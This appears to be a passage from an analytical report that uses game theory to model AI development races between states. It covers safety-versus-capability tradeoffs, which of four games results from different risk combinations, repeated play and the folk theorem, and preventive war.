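Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With full enmity and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the gap shrinks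 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. If the gap stays at 0.3 but enmity is halved, the chance falls from 70 to 40 per cent.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so only teams with a capability below en − e + 1 take risks.

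Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, meaning that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely in every column, and so does greater enmity. Extra teams raise the risk here because each competitor gives the others a reason to take fewer precautions, even though only one team ever builds an AI. The 41 per cent risk of five independent projects had a different source, since each extra project brought another chance of failure. A real race could have both problems.

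Information usually increases the danger in this model because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak may gamble on low safety, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut its own safety. But when enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if two teams know everything and 78 per cent if each knows only its own capability. More competition can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

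### Whether closer races are riskier

The formula s = Δ/e implies that a project becomes riskier as its rival catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its dangers, and finds that catching up does not always raise the risk. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind avoids the risky technology until it catches up. But a bitter enemy that is only slightly behind cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

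There is a similar disagreement about whether rivals are safer when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states with this knowledge may compete less if they are far apart, but may drastically reduce safety if they are close. On balance, they find public knowledge less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in which the higher score always wins, and this may be why knowledge looks so harmful in their results. A government that expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to accept their conclusion than one that expects followers to keep pace.

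Even when each racer's own risk is fixed, the total risk can depend on who finishes first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state builds superintelligence first and none if a pausing state does. For evenly matched states, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty plotted, a lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time, so the total risk is about 12 per cent. If both race, it rises to 15 per cent. In the notation used here, c is about 0.12L and d about 0.03L. One state's decision to pause lowers the total risk slightly because that state might still finish first.

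### Which rule suits which danger

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race may go on to build its own superintelligence, adding to the danger. A misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, might then come from either project, as it could if the risks were independent. But the two risks would probably be correlated. If American and Chinese developers rely on similar training methods, and those methods produce systems that nobody can control, both projects are likely to fail. If each project carries a 10 per cent risk and the risks are perfectly correlated, the second project adds nothing to the total and d is zero. With partial correlation, the total is between 10 and 19 per cent. The second project also adds nothing if the first superintelligence prevents anyone from building another.

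Theft and misuse are closer to weakest-link risks. A thief who wants a powerful model can target the least secure project that has one. If one company's model refuses to help a terrorist, the terrorist can turn to a less careful company's model.

Accidents are more varied. An AI system that runs a power grid can fail in one country without affecting the other country's system, so these risks are roughly independent. Military accidents can make each other worse. If one country's system mistakes an exercise for an attack, people may have time to correct the error, but they have less time if the other country's forces also respond automatically. A single value of d can't describe all these dangers, and a state's restraint may greatly reduce one without reducing another.

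### Whether both states would lose equally

Using the same L for both states assumes that a catastrophe would hurt them equally. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defends this by arguing that nobody can be excluded from existential risk, so a hasty winner faces the same danger of losing control as everyone else. The assumption matters in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the risk cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy because it is identical in every player's payoff. Assuming equal harm seems reasonable for human extinction, but less so for a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

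Brooks raises a similar objection to the story of Anarchia, which is that a nervous landowner can build a dyke around his own land, including the inland side. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. The first needs a dyke three times as long as one side of the island. The second can then use the inland part of it and build only two more lengths. Together they build five lengths, when four would have protected the whole island. Despite the extra length, the careful owner no longer depends on the careless one. A country could similarly secure its computer networks or stockpile vaccines, which would help against a cyberattack or an engineered virus but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

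The country that creates a risk may also suffer less from it than others do. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country may be better able than another to push the risks of misaligned AGI onto others. If a lone racer creates a 10 per cent risk but would lose only 0.4L, its expected loss is 0.04L, while the expected loss of a rival that would lose the full L is 0.10L. The racer therefore has less reason to stop than it would if it bore all the damage.

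Spreading the harm to careful competitors does not correct this. *To regulate or not* (2019) varies how much of its payoff a safe team loses when an unsafe one causes a disaster, from none to all, and finds little difference in the results. The unsafe team loses its own payoff in every version, so harm to the safe team gives it no added reason for caution. In the race experiment in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe choices move a company forward faster but make it more likely to lose all its earnings if it wins. Its rival loses nothing from that failure, so players have reason to fear only their own recklessness.

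## Which fears produce which game

The racing gain and the risks from each racer are enough to determine which of the four games two equal states are playing. The simplest starting model, by Abraham and colleagues, has a racing gain and a shared risk but no separate risk from a second racer.

### The one-shot model

In this game, exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The builder receives a payoff of A, and the other country receives B, its gain from adopting its rival's technology. Each country either races or shows restraint. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of building AGI. If only one races, the other builds AGI with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c when AGI arrives, whichever of them builds it.

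If both restrain, each is equally likely to get A or B, so its expected payoff is the average of the two, m = (A + B)/2. Suppose one of them races instead. Its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. The racing gain is therefore:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The lone racer gets m + g − c. Its rival's chance of being first falls by the same amount, so the rival gets m − g − c. If both race, their chances are even again and each gets m − c.

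If its rival restrains, a state gets m by restraining and m + g − c by racing, so it gains by racing only if g is greater than c. If its rival races, the state gets m − g − c by restraining and m − c by racing. Racing is then better by g, however large c is, because the rival has already imposed that cost on both of them. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when g exceeds c. When c exceeds g, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

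If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, then m is 6 and g is 0.25 × 8, or 2. With these values, a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces a stag hunt.

Whatever one country gains from g, the other loses. Their payoffs add up to 2m if both restrain and to 2m − 2c if anyone races, so racing redistributes the prize without enlarging it and adds only risk for the pair. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates similar forces in a scenario with three competing AI companies. The scenario assumes that racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which the best common rule on research spending would cut to 6 per cent. If arriving early no longer helped a company to win the prize, the chance would be 12 per cent even without a common rule. If the companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own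 research created, instead of a third of it, the chance would be 33 per cent. Removing competition for the prize therefore lowers the risk more in this scenario, but that competition does most harm when each company also ignores most of the danger it creates.

Abraham and colleagues also consider chicken and a game in which restraint is the only equilibrium, and they call both unrealistic for AGI. With a single fixed cost, racing is the better reply to a rival that races whenever g is positive, so both games require g to be negative. They are wrong to suggest that chicken could arise if restraint made a country more likely to be first and second place were also worth more than first. Those two reversals cancel and leave g positive. In their model, chicken requires c to be negative, which would mean that reckless development benefits everyone.

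If only one of the reversals holds, g is negative and the game is harmony. This would happen if coming second were an advantage. For example, a country that could cheaply copy a finished system would have no wish to build one first.

### Adding the second racer's risk

The extension below is this report's own, though Abraham and colleagues suggest a change of this kind for future work. It adds the second racer's risk, d, to the cost of mutual racing and leaves the rest of the model alone:

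| Outcome for the state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | m |
| It races alone (T) | m + g − c |
| It restrains alone (S) | m − g − c |
| Both race (P) | m − c − d |

If the rival restrains itself, the state still compares g with c. If the rival races, the state now gets m − g − c by restraining itself and m − c − d by racing, so racing is better only if g exceeds d. Joining the race still improves the state's chance of being first, but it makes the race more dangerous. In Jervis's terms, a state has an offensive incentive to race when g exceeds c and a defensive incentive when g exceeds d.

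These two comparisons produce the four games. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 as before, so that g is 2, they also reproduce the four sets of payoffs given at the start:

| Game | Condition | c | d | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | g is above both c and d | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | g is above d but below c | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | g is above c but below d | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
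| Harmony | g is below both c and d | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

Deadlock cannot occur here, because mutual restraint is better than mutual racing by c + d. If g is positive, harmony in Oye's stricter sense cannot occur either, because racing alone is better than restraining alone by 2g.

### What each fear changes

Fear of a rival's dominance lowers B. A government that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy might value second place at −10 instead of 2. The difference between first and second is then 20, and g rises from 2 to 5. That is higher than every value of c and d in the table, so all four games become prisoner's dilemmas. The average payoff m falls from 6 to 0, but this doesn't affect either comparison because m appears in all four payoffs.

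This fear gives a state a reason to race only if racing affects who wins. If x were 0.45, a state that restrained would be nearly as likely to be first as a state that raced. The gain from racing would then be 0.05 × 20, or 1, even for the government that dreads coming second, and the game in the table would remain a stag hunt. A government that is terrified of its rival may therefore still have little to gain from racing if it thinks that chips, talent or luck will decide who wins.

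Fear of losing control raises L, the loss from a catastrophe. Both c and d rise in proportion to L, so their ratio stays the same. A large enough L always ends the prisoner's dilemma, but which game replaces it depends on how the risks from the two projects combine. The next table shows which game results as L increases, with g kept at 2 and the illustrative probabilities used earlier for each way of combining risks.

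| How the risks combine | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt or chicken | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (10% if one races, 10% if both do) | L below 20 | Stag hunt, L above 20 | Never |
| Independent (10%, 19%) | L below 20 | Stag hunt, L from 20 to 22.2 | L above 22.2 |
| Sum (10%, 20%) | L below 20 | Neither | L above 20 |
| Best shot (0%, 10%) | L below 20 | Chicken, L above 20 | Never |
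| Risks that feed on each other (2%, 30%) | L below 7.1 | Chicken, L from 7.1 to 100 | L above 100 |

Weakest-link risk never produces chicken, because d is 0 and any gain from racing exceeds it. This holds even for a state that thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than losing.

Independent risks never produce chicken either, because d is always smaller than c. At a risk of 10 per cent per project, c and d are so close that the stag hunt covers only a narrow range of L, and a slight increase in L takes the states from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony. The range is wider when each project is more dangerous. At 50 per cent each, c is 0.5L and d is 0.25L, so the stag hunt lasts from L = 4 to L = 8.

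Correlated risks also widen the range in which the game is a stag hunt. If two projects with a 10 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 14 per cent, d is 0.04L and the stag hunt runs from 20 to 50. Two governments that expect American and Chinese systems to fail for the same reasons are therefore more likely to face a problem of trust. If they expected separate accidents, each could decide to hold back without waiting for the other.

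The game is Chicken only if the second racer adds more danger than the first. That happens under the best-shot rule, but the more likely cause is that racing makes each project more reckless. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that competition pushes states to move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable, and to accept faster but more dangerous routes to superintelligence. A state with no competitor would face less of that pressure.

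They also argue that racing could cause a war, but this is weaker evidence that the game is chicken. A state might attack a rival's lone project because it had none of its own, and that danger belongs in c. But some dangers of war depend on both states racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. That mistake is easier to make when both have large programmes whose strength nobody can measure.

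### Where other models fall

The formulas also work in reverse. Given the four payoffs of any game between equal states, g = (T − S)/2, c = R − (T + S)/2, and d = (T + S)/2 − P. This makes it possible to compare models with quite different assumptions.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They give each state 10 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. (If their printed table lists the row player's payoff first, as is usual, the 2 and the 0 are swapped. Cooperation would then be dominant, which contradicts their text.) The payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 imply a g of 1, a c of 9 and a d of 0. The second racer therefore adds no risk, although much of their case is that competition makes development more dangerous. If they gave that argument substantial weight in the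 payoffs, d would exceed 1 and the trust dilemma would become harmony. This would strengthen their case for restraint, but lack of trust would no longer be the obstacle.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also sets d to 0, since it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, a 10 per cent chance of doom makes both g and c 0.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below 10 per cent and a stag hunt when it is above. In a comment under the essay, its author adds that harmony becomes possible if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, which amounts to making d positive.

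In the RAND model, making second place worse can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, while according to the essay it never can. The conclusions differ because restraint is defined differently in each. In the essay, a state whose rival pauses can pause too, and then nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses. Its reason to build is the prospect of winning, weighed against doom, so how bad it would be to come second does not affect its choice. In the RAND model, restraint only slows development, and one of the two countries still builds AGI. A state that shows restraint alongside its rival therefore still has an even chance of coming second, and the worse second place is, the more it wants to improve those odds.

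A government that fears its rival's dominance should therefore find a complete halt easier to accept than a slower race, provided it can be sure its rival has halted too. If the rival cheats, the loss is as bad as it would be without a halt.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) provides a published counterpart to c and d. The chance of catastrophe in its model is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone, 0.6 if it pauses alone and 1 if both advance. These payoffs imply that g is 1.3, c is 0.6 and d is 0.9, though part of c and d is the expense of racing rather than danger. The second country to advance adds more danger than the first, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because g is larger than both c and d.

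Under Gan's formulas, the game would become chicken if the risk with two racers were above about 53 per cent, because a country would then do better to pause while its rival advanced. It would instead become a stag hunt if the risk with one racer were above 34 per cent, because a country would then no longer gain by breaking a mutual pause. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Still, the change in risk needed to produce either game is not very large compared with the disagreement among experts about these risks.

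Roussel and colleagues calculate two thresholds for each state. One is the cost of catastrophe at which it would pause if its rival paused, and the other is the cost at which it would pause even if its rival raced. They measure this cost in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot, their formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is below 1.6, a stag hunt between the two figures, and harmony above 8.9. If technological uncertainty is twice as high, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, since racing is then less likely to change who wins. Chicken does not appear at either level, since a second racer adds much less risk than the first in their model. (They find a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard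 races, but only between unequal states.)

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get the same sequence from a model in which two companies keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond what is safe. They compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are equilibria when it is intermediate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high. They model companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

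Harmony is a little surprising there, because when a single project determines the danger, d should be 0 and racing should always be the better reply to a racer. But the leading company in this model determines the danger by itself, so it can reduce the danger by pausing while its rival is still catching up. The one-shot model has no such leader, so its predictions about weakest-link risks may be too pessimistic when one state has a clear lead.

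### Limits of the model

The four regions apply to two equal states with the same g, c and d. If the states differ in strength or in what they fear, each has its own values, and they may be playing different games. The regions also assume that each state chooses only once. Abraham and colleagues go on to study a repeated version in which states can respond to each other's earlier choices.

The choice between racing and restraint is cruder than the one governments face. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, to keep developing while putting more effort into safety, but expect it to be best only in very specific circumstances. An intermediate speed could matter more if most of the danger came from the last increase in pace. A state could then avoid most of c by giving up a small part of g, so its best option would be neither racing nor restraint.

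A more serious flaw is that the RAND model and the extension subtract the expected harm from a catastrophe but still count the prize in full, as if the winner could enjoy it afterwards. In Gan's model, Roussel and colleagues' model and the essay, a catastrophe destroys the prize, which makes racing less attractive. Suppose a lone racer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize and does each state additional harm L. Racing alone would be worth 8 without the danger, so it is now worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1L. Mutual restraint, still worth 6, becomes the better choice once L exceeds 12, compared with 20 in the original model. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent, racing alone would be worth at most 4, and mutual restraint would be stable even if the catastrophe did no harm beyond destroying the prize.

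## The prisoner's dilemma and whether repeated play can end it

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where g is 2, c is 1 and d is 0, a state that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability t expects racing to beat restraint by g − tc. That advantage is 2 if the state is sure its rival will race and 1 if it is sure its rival will show restraint, so trust narrows the advantage but can't remove it. For a state that dreads its rival's dominance, with g at 5, the advantage is 4 even under complete trust.

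Promises don't help either, because each state wants the other to hold back regardless of its own plans. A state that intends to race therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as one that intends to keep its word.

Public statements in favour of a pause are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In all four games, a player can prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a player who is certain that the others have paused would still gain by carrying on.

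Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not make this distinction when they conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. They point out that cooperation, like racing, can stop an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage. That helps to show that mutual restraint beats mutual racing, which is true in every prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion also requires that a state would be worse off if it raced against a rival that restrains itself. They support this by arguing that the risks are larger and the prize smaller than racers suppose, which amounts to saying that c is high and g is low.

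### Repeated play

A nuclear arms race can also be a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives an example in which building weapons costs 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. Each state gets 0 if neither builds and −1 if both do, but either can get 1 by building alone. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless agreed to limit their arsenals. This was possible partly because the competition went on year after year, so each could answer a violation by building more missiles.

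Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma above in a series of rounds, and after each round there is a fixed chance of another. Both restrain until one of them races, and from then on both race. A state that cheats by racing first gets 7 instead of 6 in that round, and then 5 instead of 6 in every later one. It gains 1 now and loses 1 in each future round, so it has nothing to gain by cheating if it expects at least one more round on average, which it does when the chance of another round is at least one half.

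The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version of it, which holds that if two players care enough about the future, a repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the other could force on them. If the players are patient, punishing a defection for a limited number of rounds is enough. The threat of permanent punishment, which the economist James Friedman studied earlier, is easy to believe because once both sides expect racing, neither can do better than race.

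The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, and in Root's model repetition makes the competition worse. There is some evidence that people respond to the chance of future rounds as the theory suggests. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó had people play prisoner's dilemmas with a random ending, and they cooperated more when another round was more likely.

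If both sides know which round is the last, the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race in it. Since they will race then anyway, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### When AGI ends the game

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the game has no known last round. The folk theorem allows for an uncertain ending, but here the largest prize comes in the last round. A state that breaks an agreement and builds AGI in the same round wins before its rival can respond.

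Abraham and colleagues examine this in a repeated version of their model. In each round, the two countries choose between racing and restraint, and AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. If AGI arrives, play stops and the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game. Otherwise, each receives an interim return from the AI it already has. This return is *a* if both restrain, *b* if both race, and *f* for a country that races alone.

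If both restrain throughout, each can expect m, its average payoff from AGI, plus a for every round before AGI arrives. The expected number of such rounds is p/(1 − p), so restraint is worth:

m + (p/(1 − p))a

Now suppose one country cheats, and both race from the next round on. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives at once and the cheat gets m + g − c. With probability p it doesn't, and the cheat gets f now, followed by the value of mutual racing. Cheating is worth:

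(1 − p)(m + g − c) + p(f + m − c + (p/(1 − p))b)

The m terms cancel, and restraint is better when:

c + (p/(1 − p))(a − b) > (1 − p)g + p(f − b)

The left side is the harm to a power that cheats, which faces a higher risk of catastrophe and loses the better interim returns that the agreement would have brought. The right side is what the cheater gains, which is the racing gain if AGI arrives before its rival reacts and one round of higher returns otherwise.

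Take g = 2, c = 1, a = 1, b = 0.5 and f = 1.2. If p is 0.9, the left side is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, and the right side is 0.2 + 0.63, or 0.83, so restraint holds easily. If p is 0.3, the left side falls to 1.21 and the right side rises to 1.61, so restraint fails. The governments, their technology and their fears are the same in both cases. An agreement can therefore be stable while AGI looks distant and collapse as it gets closer.

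Restraint here depends entirely on the threat of punishment. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose one course at the start and stick to it. With these payoffs, such countries would race at any value of p, because racing alone yields more than mutual restraint both when AGI arrives (7 against 6) and when it doesn't (1.2 against 1).

Patience has less effect in this model than in the usual theorem. The model has no discounting, so its governments care as much about the distant future as the present, but they still cheat at p = 0.3 because they don't expect the competition to last.

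The two fears move the breaking point in opposite directions. The last column of the table assumes that a round lasts six months.

| Case | g | c | Restraint fails if the chance of AGI in a round is above | Average time to AGI at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 | 1 | 55% | 11 months |
| More fear of the rival's dominance | 5 | 1 | 32% | 19 months |
| More fear of losing control | 2 | 1.5 | 75% | 8 months |

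If c rises above g, the game is a stag hunt even when played only once, and with these interim returns restraint can last no matter how close AGI is.

### If the end is in sight

A constant p means that AGI never gets any closer, but Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of its arrival may grow as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both governments know that p will be 0.9 until a certain date and 0.3 after it. Both will race after that date. In the last round before it, neither has anything to lose by cheating, since the race is coming anyway, and cheating brings an expected 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. So both race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, which means that an agreement may never start if both governments can foresee its collapse.

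*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that a small change in one payoff can determine whether cooperation is possible. In its example, the players get 2 each by cooperating and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gets x and leaves the other with −3. The chance of another round starts high and falls towards 50 per cent without ever reaching it. If x is 4, cooperation requires a chance of at least 50 per cent, so it can last if the decline is slow enough. If x is 5, it requires at least 60 per cent. Because the chance eventually drops below that, cooperation is impossible even in the first round, however slow the decline.

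In *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995) found conditions under which some games can sustain cooperation even as the chance of continuing falls to zero. The two-choice prisoner's dilemma can't be one of them, because the chance of continuing would eventually fall below the minimum that cooperation requires.

Real governments are less certain about dates than these players, which helps cooperation. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) shows that cooperation can survive when each player privately knows a deadline, even if the deadlines are strongly correlated. Fudenberg and Maskin find that a small chance that the other player is irrational can also sustain cooperation in a long game with a fixed end. Neither result removes the underlying problem if both governments come to agree that AGI is months away.

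Benoît and Krishna answer that players can cooperate early on if the final stage has more than one equilibrium, because they can then threaten each other with the worse one. For AI, this could happen if leaders became more afraid of losing control as systems grew more powerful. If c exceeded g by the final rounds, those rounds would be a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Each government could then credibly threaten to race at the end if the other cheated earlier.

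### Other weak points

A round is the time it takes a state to notice cheating and respond. If a cheating state can race for k rounds before its rival reacts, the right side of the condition becomes (1 − p^k)(g + (p/(1 − p))(f − b)). At p = 0.9, with AGI ten rounds away on average, restraint survives a delay of ten rounds but not eleven. At p = 0.6, with AGI two and a half rounds away on average, a delay of two rounds is enough to end it. Inspections that are fast enough to sustain restraint when AGI is distant may therefore be too slow when it is near.

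Fudenberg and Koh find a similar result in a model where companies can pace their development and each hides its newest work for a fixed time before releasing it. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies keep pacing together only if this lag is short enough. For example, if safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of development, a company that races throughout a one-year lag gains a lead of half a year, which its rival can't recover by racing in return. If the danger is low, openness about internal models doesn't make pacing stable, and if the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any lag.

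The assumption that a exceeds b, meaning that two restrained countries do better than two racing ones until AGI arrives, is more doubtful. It could be true if racing is mostly wasted expense, but faster development also produces better products sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes the opposite assumption. Its players each earn 1 in a round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. Over a whole race, mutual safety is worth 59 and mutual unsafe play 68, before allowing for the risk of disaster that unsafe players build up. Mutual safety is the better outcome only if that risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

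With those returns in the RAND model, a − b is −1, and each further round of waiting makes restraint less attractive. At p = 0.9, the left side of the condition is 1 − 9, or −8. Restraint would then be hardest to sustain while AGI was far off, because governments would be giving up years of growth to avoid a remote danger. Whether short timelines hurt or help an agreement therefore depends on how much governments lose by holding back in the meantime, which the RAND analysis doesn't estimate.

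The model also treats the two states as equal, and the most important part of that simplification here is that both have the same estimate of p. If one thinks p is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.3, the second will break the agreement and the first will follow, so the lower estimate determines the outcome. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

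### Changing the payoffs

Since punishment may come too late, it would be safer to make racing less attractive, for example by sharing the benefits. Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If the winner hands over 2, the places are worth 8 and 4. The difference halves, and g falls from 2 to 1, which is no more than c. Any larger transfer turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the average payoff stays at 6.

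Sharing the prize can greatly reduce the danger rivals accept, but it doesn't remove every reason to hurry. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, two companies compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. When their shares depend on who is ahead, they may keep developing until the rate at which disaster strikes reaches 0.8. When they split the prize evenly regardless of who is ahead, they stop at 0.3. They still accept some danger because better technology makes the prize bigger.

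Cooperation can even increase the danger if it speeds up AI development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary to help developers share intellectual property and the gains from joint research. The paper argues that this arrangement would raise total expected damage unless developers also paid a fee for the acceleration.

The larger obstacle is that the winner has to share after it has won. By then the game is over, so the loser has no later round in which to punish a broken promise, just as it had none in which to punish racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a share for the follower in its payoff formula but treats it as likely to be close to zero. A sharing agreement would be more convincing if each side received something beforehand that the other couldn't take back, such as a working copy of every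 new model. But a government that fears its rival's dominance is likely to be reluctant to give that rival its models.

Penalties directly reduce the payoff from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 removes the gain from racing against a restrained rival and turns the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of more than 2 makes restraint better even against a rival that races. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that regulating resources and binding companies to commitments can improve welfare in some circumstances. A government can enforce such rules on companies, but the United States and China would have to penalise each other, and the penalty would have to take effect before AGI arrived.

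A state can also make second place less bad without its rival's help. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States become more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If this raised the American value of second place from 2 to more than 6, American g would fall below 1, and the United States would no longer gain by breaking mutual restraint. China's racing gain would fall only if American resilience also reduced what China could win by coming first.

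## Preventive war against a rival about to pull ahead

A state that expects to fall behind can race, restrain itself, or attack while it still has a fair chance of winning. The attack is preventive if the state would rather fight now than fight or give way later, when its rival will be stronger. It is pre-emptive if the state believes its enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

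Writers on AI often use "preventive" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably. Katzke and Futerman describe an attack on an unfinished superintelligence project as pre-emptive, but it would be preventive, because its purpose would be to stop a shift in power. The two kinds of attack also have different remedies. Pulling back missiles may calm a rival that expects an attack tomorrow, but it does little to calm one that expects to be helpless in two years.

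### Why a promise is not enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division of whatever two states are disputing should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one. They may misjudge each other because each has reasons to hide their state's strength and resolve. Or they may see a deal that both prefer to war and reject it because one side could not be trusted to keep it. Political scientists call this second obstacle a commitment problem.

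Fearon's example for pre-emptive war is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on a truce. Repeating the game doesn't help, because a man who is shot in the first round can't retaliate in the next. Suppose each of two states has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30 per cent chance if the other does. Then no peaceful division is secure if the damage war would do to the two states together is worth less than 40 per cent of what they are fighting over.

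Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has alone caused many wars. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Preventive motives seem to have mattered more. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise not to use its future strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. The promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

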